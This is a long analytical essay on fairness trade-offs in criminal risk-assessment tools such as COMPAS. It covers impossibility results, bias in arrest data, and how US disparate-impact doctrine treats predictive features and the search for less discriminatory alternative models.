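If the positive predictive value (the share of people flagged as high risk who go on to reoffend) and the false negative rate are the same for both groups but the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ. With a positive predictive value of 60%, a false negative rate of 40% and the Broward County base rates, the false positive rate is 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. A developer could equalise the false positive rates only by letting the positive predictive values or the false negative rates differ.

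Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They require calibration in a strict sense, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend in each group. They also require reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise for people who do not reoffend. Call these two averages x and y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

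px + (1 − p)y = p, or equivalently y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p).

The left side of the second equation is the same for both groups, so the right side must be too, and the base rates must therefore be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 1 and y is 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can nearly meet all three conditions only if one of these two cases nearly holds.

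People sometimes cite these theorems as proof that fairness costs accuracy, but they only show that some fairness conditions conflict with others, and parity is not among them. Chouldechova defines it and then sets it aside as "a difficult criterion to motivate in the recidivism prediction setting". (The "disparate impact" in Chouldechova's title means harsher average penalties for one group, not the legal doctrine.)

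A perfect predictor has equal error rates because it makes no errors in either group, but it violates parity whenever base rates differ. When the court in the first example flags 300 people in each group, it satisfies parity but makes the error rates unequal. The false positive rate rises from zero to 12.5% in group A, and the false negative rate rises from zero to 25% in group B. The other two rates stay at zero.

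If base rates differ between groups, a useful tool cannot both have equal error rates and flag the same share of each group. The share of a group that it flags is p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR, where p is the group's rate of reoffending, FNR is the false negative rate and FPR is the false positive rate. If the error rates are the same for both groups but p is not, the flagged shares can be equal only if 1 − FNR equals FPR, which means the tool flags reoffenders no more often than anyone else.

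### When arrests stand in for crimes

All the figures for Broward County count arrests, not crimes. In 2015, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, according to FBI statistics cited by Chouldechova. Where uneven policing distorts the recorded base rates, a tool can become better at predicting crime even as its measured accuracy falls.

For example, suppose two groups each contain 500 young people and 500 older people. In both groups, half of the young people and 30% of the older people commit a new offence, so the true base rate is 40% in each group. Group A lives in an area where the police catch 40% of offenders, and group B in an area where they catch 80%.

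| | Commit an offence | Arrested for it |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, young | 50% | 20% |
| Group A, older | 30% | 12% |
| Group B, young | 50% | 40% |
| Group B, older | 30% | 24% |

The recorded base rates are 16% in group A and 32% in group B. A tool trained on arrests that uses both age and area will rank older people in group B above young people in group A. If a court flags the half of defendants that the tool ranks as riskiest, it will flag everyone in group B and nobody in group A. A tool that uses only age will flag the young people in both groups, which achieves parity.

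| | Tool with age and area | Tool with age only |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged in A and B | 0 and 1,000 | 500 and 500 |
| Accuracy, judged by arrests | 58% | 56% |
| Accuracy, judged by offences | 50% | 60% |

Judged by arrests, dropping the area costs two points of accuracy. Judged by offences, it gains ten.

Suppose that, among people who are alike on a model's other features, those with a certain feature are more likely to be arrested but less likely to offend. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed that a model trained on arrests and linear in this feature will usually predict offending better without it. Neighbourhood can be such a feature. Of two people with the same number of past arrests, the one from the more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer crimes but is more likely to be arrested again.

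Another test used 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. One model used age and past arrests, and a second added whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knows who really reoffended, so the researchers simulated the offences. The case for leaving location out therefore depends on how strongly neighbourhood is assumed to affect offending, and it is stronger when the assumed effect is weaker.

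Some data sets contain both biased and unbiased labels, so researchers can measure accuracy against each without simulating bias. *ABCFair* (2024) compares fairness methods on school performance data of this kind. After training on the biased labels, fairer models were less accurate on those labels but more accurate on the unbiased ones. The methods with the best results on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. Other kinds of bias are harder to correct. *How to be fair?* (2024) reports that Wick and colleagues called the trade-off a false notion after adding bias to a data set, but that all except one of their fairness-aware models failed when the bias lay in who entered the data. Court records may have both biased labels and biased selection, because the police decide who appears in them.

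In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), Cofone and Khern-am-nuai apply this argument to COMPAS, partly in reply to Corbett-Davies and colleagues. They argue that the supposed loss of accuracy from fairness constraints is measured against predictions of rearrest as the ideal, even though rearrest data magnify racial disparities. They conclude that when the goal is to predict crime rather than rearrest, fairness constraints on COMPAS do not reduce the accuracy that matters.

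That conclusion holds only if the true base rates are closer together than the recorded ones, and the evidence for this varies by offence. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that heavier policing may distort arrest data, but they chose violent crime partly because the distortion is likely to be smaller there. They cite Skeem and Lowenkamp, who note that the racial distribution of people arrested for violent offences matches what victims report. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that they know of no evidence that black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, and that reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist. But without such data, nobody can show that the rates are equal either. Their objection is strong against tools that predict any arrest, including arrests for drug possession, but weaker against the 9% estimate, which concerns violent crime.

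### Mayson's argument about prediction

Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, agrees that arrest is a poor proxy for crime but rejects parity as the remedy. Mayson compares prediction to a mirror, since it assumes that the future will resemble the past. If the police have arrested black people more often than white people, an accurate prediction of arrests will reproduce that difference, whether made by software or by a judge's intuition. Removing inputs that correlate with race cannot eliminate the disparity without making the tool less accurate, and equalising the results means ranking people within racial groups instead of by individual risk. Since true offending rates are generally unknown, an adjusted tool would no longer match the arrest data, and no one could show that it matched actual offending.

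A supporter of parity can answer that leaving the scores alone also means guessing that the police catch offenders at the same rate in every group. Mayson does not make that guess, and concludes that if no data fairly represent the crimes that matter, courts have no basis for predicting them and should not detain people because of such predictions. This is consistent, but gives little guidance to a court that will detain some defendants whatever the quality of its data. Mayson also expects judges' own predictions to be as unequal as the software's, so abandoning the software would not solve the problem.

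Where the data are good enough, Mayson would respond to risk with support instead of restraint whenever possible. This also changes the consequences of losing accuracy to achieve parity. If a high score leads to a place on a treatment programme, a false positive may waste money, but it does not put a harmless person in jail.

### How large the cost is in practice

The best-known evidence that fairness can require little loss of accuracy comes from programmes that offer help. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied four such programmes: mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas; housing inspections in San Jose; support for pupils at risk of dropping out in El Salvador; and fundraising for American classrooms. Each could reach only a limited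 number of people or projects, such as 500 people in Johnson County. The researchers measured accuracy by how many of those selected had the predicted problem.

Without correction, the models found people in need much more often in some groups than in others. In Johnson County, the model was about 50% more likely to find a white person in need than a non-white person in need. Rodolfa and colleagues gave each group its own threshold so that the model would find the same share of people in need in every group, then tested the thresholds on later data. Accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four cases.

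Equal success in finding people in need is a condition on error rates, so the result does not show that statistical parity requires little loss of accuracy. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that they lost so little accuracy because a programme that can help only a few people selects from the top of the ranking, where those just above and just below the threshold are about equally likely to need help. Swapping them makes little difference, just as swapping defendants with risks of 18% and 12% adds only 0.06 expected crimes. They expect larger losses where a programme reaches further down the ranking, or where the features predict much less well for one group.

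Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied the same method of adjusting thresholds to data from several fields. Imposing parity reduced accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points on COMPAS and census income data, and by 7 to 13 points on health-care data. On data about who passes the bar exam, the drop ranged from 1 to 16 points depending on the type of model. These figures don't isolate the effect of parity, because the adjustment also changed the models' objective to balanced accuracy.

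The small loss of accuracy on the COMPAS data did not bring full parity either. Among racial groups with at least 30 people in the test data, the gap between the most and least flagged groups fell from 20–39 points to 16–20 points. Narla's results for consumer loans show another way parity can mislead. One model had predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest borrowers as for the richest. The adjusted model brought this ratio close to 1, but only by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, twice the actual default rate of 20%.

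In some fields, accuracy and fairness improve together. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) uses 26 million US home sales to study property tax. Local assessors tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay too much. In simulated assessments, gains in accuracy coincided with gains in fairness more than 99% of the time. But fairness here means taxing homes in proportion to their value, which a perfectly accurate assessment does by definition. Under statistical parity, even a perfect predictor is unfair whenever base rates differ between groups.

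The property tax study also shows that the trade-off depends on the starting point. Many assessors use crude methods, so they can improve fairness and accuracy at the same time. The trade-off begins only at the Pareto frontier, the set of models that can't be made fairer without becoming less accurate, or more accurate without becoming less fair. A developer can't be sure where that frontier lies, because finding it exactly would require complete knowledge of the population. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) calculate how close a developer can get with limited data, and find that the limitation affects groups unequally. Below the frontier, a developer may find an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups, which is the kind of alternative a plaintiff looks for at the last stage of a disparate-impact case.

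If a court already has a good model and sound records of violent crime, parity makes its decisions less accurate, and the loss grows steeply as the court approaches full equality. The court closes the gap in detention rates by releasing defendants from one group and detaining lower-risk defendants from the other. The first swaps involve people with almost the same risk, so they reduce accuracy very little, but the difference in risk grows with later swaps. If defendants are spread evenly over the levels of risk between the two final thresholds, closing half of the gap loses only about a quarter as much accuracy as closing all of it.

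## When a feature that predicts well is justified

After a plaintiff proves that a feature widens the gap between groups, a court must still decide whether business necessity justifies the feature and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Both decisions depend on how well the feature predicts, but courts have never settled how much predictive value is enough, or how much of it an institution must give up to narrow the gap.

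### What counts as necessary

*Griggs* required a "manifest relationship" between a hiring requirement and the job. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court explained how an employer must prove this relationship. Albemarle ran a paper mill in North Carolina that had once reserved its better jobs for white workers, and it required applicants for those jobs to pass tests of general ability. Shortly before the trial, it hired a psychologist, who compared current employees' test scores with their supervisors' rankings of them. The scores matched the rankings in some groups of jobs but not in others.

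The Court rejected the study. The supervisors had ranked people by standards so vague that nobody could tell what the scores were predicting. The employees in the study were also experienced and nearly all white, whereas the applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white. *Albemarle* therefore requires, in addition to a correlation, that the outcome be a sound measure of something the job needs and that the people in the study resemble those the employer will test.

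Later decisions set a lower standard. In *New York City Transit Authority v. Beazer* (1979), the Court accepted a rule against hiring methadone users because it significantly served safety and efficiency, even if those goals did not require it. In *Wards Cove* (1989), the Court similarly considered whether a practice serves the employer's legitimate goals "in a significant way", and added that it need not be essential. Congress then instructed courts to return to the law before *Wards Cove*, but that law includes both *Albemarle* and *Beazer*.

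Some lower courts have been stricter. In *Bradley v. Pizzaco of Nebraska* (1993), a federal appeals court ruled against a pizza company that banned beards for delivery drivers. The ban excluded many black men with a skin condition that makes shaving difficult or impossible. The court required a "compelling need" for the ban, and the company could easily have made a medical exception.

*El v. SEPTA* (2007), a case about criminal records, comes closer to risk prediction. A driver for disabled passengers in Philadelphia lost his job because of a 40-year-old murder conviction. The appeals court held that a policy of excluding people for past convictions must accurately distinguish applicants who pose an unacceptable risk from those who do not. The transit agency still won, because its experts testified that the risk never quite disappears and the driver offered no expert to contradict them.

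The wording also varies between statutes. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the law at the time. An employer's practice had to be job-related and consistent with business necessity. A landlord's or mortgage lender's practice had to be necessary to achieve a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory" interest, and other lenders' practices had to meet "a legitimate business need".

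The most lenient reading would accept any practice with a rational purpose. Even *Wards Cove* did not go that far, since it ruled out insubstantial justifications. But a court that accepts any measurable correlation as proof of necessity comes close to this reading, because developers rarely keep a feature that doesn't correlate with the outcome.

### Does a predictive model justify itself?

Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, argued that employment law would probably allow most hiring models, because courts let an employer defend a test by showing that its results predict job performance. A model's developer chooses an outcome, such as sales or length of service, and the software searches the data for whatever predicts it. If the outcome is legitimate, building the model also produces the evidence the employer needs for its defence. The plaintiff would have to show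 that the correlations are spurious, which is seldom practical. Yet real correlations may still reflect past prejudice, other people's discrimination or flawed data.

The argument applies directly to courts' risk tools. If the neighbourhood safety item helps a tool predict rearrest, its predictive value seems to justify using it, even if the item partly predicts where the police patrol.

Pauline Kim, a law professor and one of Black's co-authors, has proposed that correlation should not be enough to justify a model. Such a model consists of correlations, so asking whether it correlates with the outcome is circular. Kim would require the employer to show that the model is statistically valid and substantively meaningful, and that errors or bias in the data do not explain its results. She bases this on a part of Title VII that forbids employers to "classify" workers in ways that deprive them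 of opportunities because of race or another protected trait. She reads it as a direct ban on biased classification, not just as a basis for applying the *Griggs* test mechanically.

*Incomprehensible Discrimination* is a reply to Barocas and Selbst, written as a judgment by the supreme court of a fictional state, Zootopia. The court holds that an employer whose model predicts a legitimate goal but has a disparate impact must explain why the model's scores are related to job performance. In *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* (2019), Scherer, King and Mrkonich would instead have the employer identify the job's essential and important functions through a proper analysis and build the model around them. They also want courts to ask whether a correlation is reasonable evidence, and to stop relying on significance tests, which correlations in very large data sets pass too easily.

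These replies would exclude different features. A demand for an explanation would stop an employer from using an unexplained link, such as one between a person's web browser and good work. It would do little to exclude neighbourhood crime, because it is easy to give a plausible reason why living among crime might lead to reoffending. Kim's demand for unbiased data is much harder to meet, because a court system could not rule out that the item partly predicts where police patrol. Whether that demand excludes the item would depend on who has to prove whether the data are biased.

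*Albemarle* is part of the answer to Barocas and Selbst. The company in that case also had a correlation, but it lost partly because the outcome was supervisors' unexplained opinions. A plaintiff could raise a similar objection to using arrests as the outcome. The comparison is imperfect, since an arrest is at least a definite event, while a supervisor's ranking may reflect only taste. Still, the decision shows that courts can examine the outcome a model predicts as well as the model's accuracy.

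### Place and risk in insurance and lending

Insurers have defended the use of location for longer than the makers of risk tools have. They argue that a price based on risk needs no further justification, because someone who is likely to cost more should pay more. They also make the practical argument that an insurer that ignores location can lose its lower-risk customers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 homes in each of two areas, and claims average $900 a year per home in one and $1,200 in the other. If it charges everyone $1,050, a competitor can offer the safer area $950 and take those customers. The first insurer is left with the other area and has to raise its price to $1,200 to cover its claims.

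A federal appeals court took this argument seriously in *NAACP v. American Family Mutual Insurance Co.* (1992). The NAACP and several of its members accused the company of redlining in Milwaukee, that is, of refusing to insure homes in certain areas, or charging more to insure them, because the residents were black. Judge Easterbrook noted that car insurance costs more in a city than in the country because congestion causes collisions, and wrote that "Risk discrimination is not race discrimination." But the court also recognised that dividing risks finely can produce the same categories as prejudice would. It held that the Fair Housing Act covers insurers that refuse or overprice home insurance because of race, and let the case continue. The company settled in 1995 for $14.5 million, so no court ruled on whether the losses in those neighbourhoods would have justified how the company treated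 them.

*Ojo v. Farmers Group* concerned credit scores instead of addresses. Patrick Ojo, a black homeowner in Texas, had made no claims on his policy, but Farmers raised his premium by 9% because of his credit information. He argued that such scores put minority customers at a disadvantage. The federal appeals court asked the Texas Supreme Court whether state law allowed insurers to use race-neutral credit factors with a racially disparate impact. The Texas court answered in 2011 that it did. That ended Ojo's case, because a federal statute protects state insurance regulation from interference by more general federal laws. Since Texas law already allowed the practice, the courts never weighed how well credit scores predict claims against the harm to minority customers.

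Mortgage regulation offers a closer parallel to the neighbourhood safety item. Black and colleagues describe two examples from a 2021 bulletin by the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In the first, an automated model for approving mortgages includes a factor that significantly lowers the acceptance rate of black borrowers but only marginally improves the prediction of risk. The agency said that continuing to use the factor would be a violation, because the model without it is a less discriminatory alternative. In the second, a model requires a higher score in certain metropolitan areas, which affects black and Latino applicants more. The higher cut-off is also a violation if dropping it would cause minimal losses and the company does not otherwise take differences between metropolitan areas into account.

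The agency tests how much a factor adds to a model that already contains the others. This test is much harder for a defendant to pass than one of whether the factor, or the model as a whole, predicts anything. It also makes more sense when the complaint is about one feature, because removing that feature loses only the accuracy that the rest of the model can't provide.

The insurers' argument about competition does not apply to courts, because low-risk defendants cannot leave for a rival court that offers better terms. If a court drops the item, its tool makes some additional errors, but nothing makes those errors grow until the tool becomes useless.

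### Many models with the same accuracy

When a disparate-impact case concerns a prediction model, the alternative considered at the third step can be built and its effects measured. Plaintiffs used to have to imagine a different practice and guess its effects. Suppose two tools each assess 100 people in group A and 100 in group B. Both correctly flag 20 people in each group and wrongly flag 20 people in total. The first makes 4 of its false alarms in group A and 16 in group B, so it flags 24 people in A and 36 in B, a gap of 12 percentage points. The second makes 10 false alarms in each group, so it flags 30 people in each and has no gap, though it is just as accurate.

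Computer scientists call the existence of many equally accurate models for the same task model multiplicity. It arises because developers work with limited data and make many arbitrary choices, such as which records to train on and which features to include. Black and colleagues compare these choices to the branches of a tree, of which a developer normally follows only one. A search for a less discriminatory alternative explores more of them:

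1. The developer chooses a measure of performance, a measure of disparity, and a tolerance for how much performance may fall.
2. The data are divided into three parts, one for training models, one for choosing between them and one for a final test.
3. The developer trains many candidates, varying the features, the training sample or the settings.
4. Candidates whose performance falls short by more than the tolerance drop out.
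5. Of those that remain, the developer picks the one with the smallest disparity on the second part of the data, then measures it again on the third.

The last measurement matters because the smallest of 100 measured gaps is probably small partly by luck.

Black and colleagues claim that when a model has a disparate impact, a less discriminatory model "almost always exists". In one of their examples, Amanda Coston and colleagues studied a criminal risk tool and found alternatives whose accuracy was within 1% of the original's and whose racial disparities in selection rates were more than 10% smaller. Another example is Upstart, an online lender whose model used data about borrowers' education. After civil rights groups raised concerns, the company let an independent monitor test the model. The monitor found that the model had a disparate impact on black borrowers and identified several alternatives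 that reduced it while performing comparably.

These findings are consistent with the proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues that parity normally reduces accuracy, because that proof concerns the best possible decisions. Black and colleagues acknowledge that with unlimited data only one model would be best, and that their argument depends on real models performing worse than that model.

### What a search can guarantee

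Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, developed a more thorough method than trying random candidates. It considers every linear model, meaning every model that adds up weighted features and approves people above a cut-off. Among those whose two error rates are no higher than the lender's, it looks for the one with the smallest disparity:

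minimise disparity(f), subject to FNR(f) ≤ FNR₀ + ε₁ and FPR(f) ≤ FPR₀ + ε₂.

Here FNR is the share of good borrowers whom the model rejects, FPR is the share of defaulters whom it approves, and the zeros mark the lender's current model. The tolerances ε₁ and ε₂ were zero or half a percentage point in most of the tests. Limiting both error rates protects the lender better than limiting only the loss of overall accuracy, because a model could approve a few more defaulters without losing accuracy if it rejected that many fewer good borrowers.

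They ran 18 audits, using three public data sets, two types of original model and three sets of market conditions. They measured disparity as the difference in false negative rate between two groups, so the results do not concern selection rates. In all 18 audits, the method found a model with a smaller disparity on the data used for the search, and in 15 the disparity was also smaller on new data. In one audit of credit applications, the disparity between people with short and long credit histories fell from 13.9 to 3.3 percentage points on the search data, and from 10.2 to 2.3 on new data.

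The guarantee about performance held up less well. On new data, both error rates in that audit were about one point higher than the original model's. At least one of the two error rates was higher in 16 of the 18 audits. The worst results came from a German data set of only 1,000 people, where one alternative approved 62% of the people who would default, compared with 34% for the original. It also rejected far fewer good borrowers, but no lender would regard the two models as interchangeable. The 15 successes out of 18 therefore show that smaller disparities often carry over to new people, but usually with an increase in at least one error rate.

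The method can also support a defendant by proving that no better model exists, which Gillis and colleagues call refutation. It proved its answer optimal in 14 of the 18 audits, with a limit of one hour each. But the proof covers only linear models, the chosen features and one data set, so a different type of model or an additional feature could still do better. A lender might also pick the measure of disparity that makes its own model look best.

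*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows why results on past data cannot settle a lawsuit. A plaintiff could propose a rule that releases everyone in the old records who turned out not to reoffend, and everyone who has come before the court since. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new data, but it is useless for the next defendant. More realistic models can have the same fault to a smaller degree. The paper concludes that an alternative must be "reasonably projected" to be at least as accurate and to have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. No formula can replace the judgment this requires, especially when a plaintiff offers a complicated model in place of a simple one.

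They also calculated when a conflict between accuracy and parity becomes unavoidable. Their measure of utility is the share of suitable people whom a rule selects minus λ times the share of unsuitable people whom it selects, where λ is the relative cost of the second kind of decision. If group 1 has the higher proportion of suitable people, some rule achieves zero disparity without loss as long as the current utility is no higher than

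U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋] × (BR₁ − BR₂).

The n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ the numbers of suitable and unsuitable people, and BR₁ and BR₂ the proportions who are suitable. Take a court with 1,000 people in each group, of whom 80% and 60% will not reoffend, and let λ be 1. Then n₊ is 1,400, n₋ is 600, and

U* = 1 − (1,000/1,400) × 0.2 = 0.86.

Using the error rates Jabri reported, COMPAS has a utility of about 0.21 for black men and 0.24 for white men. COMPAS is too inaccurate for the arithmetic alone to make a trade-off unavoidable, as was also the case with Zhao and Gordon's bound.

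But this result assumes that the rule can use people's actual outcomes, which no court knows in advance. Laufer and colleagues say that it defeats the argument that no alternative could exist, but does not show that anyone can find one. They prove that finding an alternative is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. However, if a firm knows the whole population, it can feasibly get arbitrarily close to the smallest disparity. A firm therefore could not excuse a large disparity by arguing that the search is hard.

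Finally, they tested the simple kind of search on two public data sets, choosing the candidate with the smallest gap from up to 100. The first contains American census records, and the task was to predict who earns more than $50,000. The changes in the table are relative to the average candidate, measured on new data.

| Type of model, and what varied | Change in gap | Change in utility | Chosen model really had the smallest gap |
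|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, training sample | −4.5 points | −0.011 | 73% |
| Logistic regression, training sample | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, training sample | −1.0 point | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest, random seed | −0.6 points | +0.013 | 30% |

All four reductions in the gap were statistically significant. The random forest, the most accurate type of model, improved slightly on both measures, while the logistic regression lost some utility. On the German credit data, which have far fewer records and had little initial disparity, none of the reductions was significant. The chosen model had the smallest true gap only about 1% of the time, the same rate as picking one of 100 candidates at random. A search that takes little compute can find small improvements if the data are plentiful, but with 1,000 records it may find only noise.

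### Who must search

Under Title VII, the plaintiff has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Black and colleagues want the defendant to show first that it searched reasonably for one, as part of proving business necessity. They argue that a model is hardly "necessary" if a modest effort would have found an equally good one with a smaller disparity. The developer already compares many candidates for accuracy and can compare their disparities with little extra work, whereas a rejected applicant has neither the model nor the training data.

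Black and colleagues find support in older cases for a duty to search for alternatives. In *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* (1971), a federal appeals court held that a practice is necessary only if no acceptable alternative would serve the purpose equally well with less racial impact. In *Albemarle*, the Supreme Court later left it to the plaintiff to show an alternative, as a third step, but that passage was not needed for the decision, and the Court did not reject *Lorillard*. The Uniform Guidelines also direct employers to look for alternatives when they validate a test. The US housing department, however, placed the burden of proving an alternative on plaintiffs in 2013, reasoning that neither party should have to prove a negative. Black and colleagues answer that a duty to make a reasonable search does not require anyone to prove that no alternative exists. No court had accepted their proposal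 when they made it, and they limit it to employment, housing and credit, explicitly excluding criminal justice.

Scherer, King and Mrkonich take nearly the opposite view. They think it is unfair to hold an employer liable for not using a model it had never heard of, so they would impose liability only if the employer had considered the alternative and rejected it. A court could still order the employer to switch in future. This rule gives developers a reason not to look for alternatives, and it penalizes some who do. In more than 60% of cases in the census experiment, the search with random forests did not select the model that later proved to have the smallest gap, because nobody could have identified it beforehand. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against treating a rejected model as evidence of wrongdoing.

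A duty to search avoids both problems if courts judge the effort by what the developer could have known. Deciding when to stop is still difficult. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) gives a method for showing that further searching is unlikely to bring much improvement. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a formal test of whether any alternative exists that is at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair. The test assumes that there is none unless the data show otherwise, so weak data favour the institution.

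*The Fair Lending Model* (2026) reports interviews with people who work on fair lending. Many said their firms search for an alternative when a model fails their tests for disparate impact. A few firms train thousands of candidate models, but methods vary widely, and interviewees complained that regulators had given no concrete guidance. Lawsuits have not provided any either. According to Gillis and colleagues, courts in lending cases rarely consider alternatives, and regulators' cases usually settle first.

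### How much accuracy may be lost

Even after a thorough search, it is unclear how good the alternative has to be. Four justices said in 1988 that it must be "equally as effective" as the existing practice, taking cost into account, and a majority adopted this view in *Wards Cove*. Congress responded by restoring the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before that decision, but the Supreme Court had not clearly defined an alternative by then. Some courts have since demanded equal effectiveness and others only comparable effectiveness. The housing department rejected the stricter standard in 2013, tried to adopt it in 2020, and returned to its earlier rule in 2023.

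Black and colleagues read the 1991 Act as favouring comparable effectiveness, since Congress meant to undo *Wards Cove*. That inference is reasonable but not certain, because Congress could have written the looser standard into the statute and did not. The authority for making institutions bear some cost is stronger. In *Lorillard*, the court rejected administrative expense as a defence. In 2015 and 2016, the US consumer finance regulator took action against the lending arms of Honda and Toyota, which let car dealers add a margin to customers' interest rates. The regulator proposed three alternative policies, all of which would have reduced the lenders' interest income.

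*Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports three recurring rules of thumb that lenders have developed for accepting an alternative model. Some accept one whose performance is within one or two percentage points of the current model's. Others accept one within the current model's margin of error, or one that still outperforms an earlier version.

The effect of a one- or two-point tolerance depends on the setting. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimate that full statistical parity in Broward County would reduce accuracy by only about 1.3 points but increase violent crime by released defendants by 9%. A two-point tolerance would therefore treat parity as a comparable alternative, and the third step would come close to requiring equal outcomes, which the doctrine is not supposed to require. The margin-of-error rule has a different flaw. An institution with less data has a wider margin, so it would have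 to accept larger losses. A tolerance stated in consequences, such as additional crimes or unpaid loans, would show more clearly what each side would give up.

### The neighbourhood safety item under each reading

Suppose a statute of this kind covered bail decisions, and a plaintiff sued a county over the neighbourhood safety item. The county assesses 1,000 people in each group. As in the earlier example, dropping the item and refitting the tool narrows the gap in detention rates from 10 percentage points to 4. If the item improves accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, the gain that Jabri measured for tract data, dropping it causes six more wrong decisions among the 2,000 people.

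| Reading of business necessity | What the county must show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any rational purpose | That crime nearby might plausibly affect reoffending | The county wins |
| *Wards Cove* | That the item serves public safety in a significant way | The county probably loses, because six decisions in 2,000 is a small contribution |
| *Albemarle* | That the item predicts a sound outcome among people like its own defendants | The county wins if the judge accepts rearrest as a sound outcome |
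| Kim | That biased data do not explain the correlation | The county probably loses, because it cannot separate crime from policing |
| *Lorillard* | That no acceptable alternative has a smaller gap | The county loses if the refitted tool counts as equally good |

The results for *Wards Cove* and *Albemarle* assume that the judge examines the item by itself. If the practice at issue is the whole tool, the county can rely on the accuracy of all the features together and would probably win under both. Examined alone, the item fares worse under *Wards Cove*, even though that is the more lenient decision. This is because the Court in *Albemarle* considered whether a test predicts anything important and did not need to consider how much a test adds to other information.

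If the county wins at this stage, the plaintiff can offer the refitted tool as an alternative. This alternative fails if the judge requires strictly equal accuracy, but succeeds if comparable accuracy is enough, since a loss of 0.3 points is well within what many lenders accept. The mortgage regulator's first example supports the same conclusion, because the item affects the gap greatly and prediction only marginally.

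Nobody has published the evidence that the county and the plaintiff would need in a real case to replace these invented figures. That would hurt the county at the second step, where it has to prove necessity, and the plaintiff at the third, unless the county had to hand over its data or show that it had searched for a less discriminatory alternative. The dispute over who must search could therefore decide the case before anyone argued about accuracy.

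COMPAS is an easier case if, as its maker's documents indicate, the item counts only towards need scales. A county would then have to defend the item as a way of choosing services, and its effect on predictions of rearrest would be irrelevant. The plaintiff could also propose an obvious alternative, in which the county keeps asking the question and gives the need scores to probation officers, but leaves them out of the report that a judge reads before deciding on detention or a sentence. The risk scores would be just as accurate, and the judge could no longer mistake a need score that reflects a bad neighbourhood for a prediction of rearrest.

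## Whether correcting a disparity is itself discrimination

A county has to look at race to find out which changes to a risk tool would narrow a racial gap. Critics of disparate-impact law object that if the county then makes one of those changes, it treats people differently because of race, which anti-discrimination law forbids. The strength of this objection depends partly on whether the correction applies a different rule to each racial group or uses race only to choose one rule for everybody.

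### Four kinds of correction

The most direct correction gives each group its own cut-off, as statistical parity normally requires. A black and a white defendant with the same risk are then treated differently solely because of race if that risk lies between the two cut-offs. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-off scores, on the basis of race or sex.

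Another method uses race only while the developer is building the tool. The software sees the race of each past defendant as it sets the weights, and looks for weights that minimise

prediction error + λ × (gap between the groups' average scores),

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on closing the gap. The finished tool never receives anyone's race, so two defendants who give the same answers get the same score.

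A developer can also keep race out of training and use it only to compare the finished models, as in the search for a less discriminatory alternative. Dropping a feature because of its disparity is the simplest version of this search, because it compares only two candidates, such as a tool with and without the neighbourhood safety item.

| Correction | Use of race in building the tool | Does the tool need the defendant's race? |
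|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs | To set each group's cut-off | Yes |
| Race in training only | To set the weights | No |
| Choosing among race-blind models | To measure each model's gap | No |
| Dropping a feature | To measure the gap with and without it | No |

### Using race only in training

Training-only methods appeal to developers who believe that the law forbids a tool to take race as an input. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, found that these methods can treat individuals more arbitrarily than separate cut-offs do. In one experiment they simulated 2,000 job applicants to an employer that had hired on experience alone. Men averaged 11 years' experience and women 5. The women also tended to have longer hair, which had never affected hiring. A published training-only method brought the hiring rates of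 men and women almost level by favouring applicants with long hair. Several short-haired women with at least 12 years' experience lost jobs they would have got under the old rule, while some less experienced men with long hair gained jobs.

The neighbourhood safety item could work the same way as hair length. In the invented court, 60% of group B and 20% of group A answer yes, so the software could narrow the gap by taking points off for a yes. That would help members of group A who live in high-crime areas but not members of group B who live in safe ones. If the court detained a fixed number of people, it would detain some of those group B members in place of people from high-crime areas.

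Lipton and colleagues also proved that separate cut-offs lose the least accuracy for any given reduction in the gap. As with swaps between defendants near a threshold, hiring more women reduces accuracy least when the employer starts with the rejected women closest to the cut-off. A tool without information on applicants' sex can't reliably identify those women. The proof assumes accurate estimates of everyone's chances, which real data may not provide.

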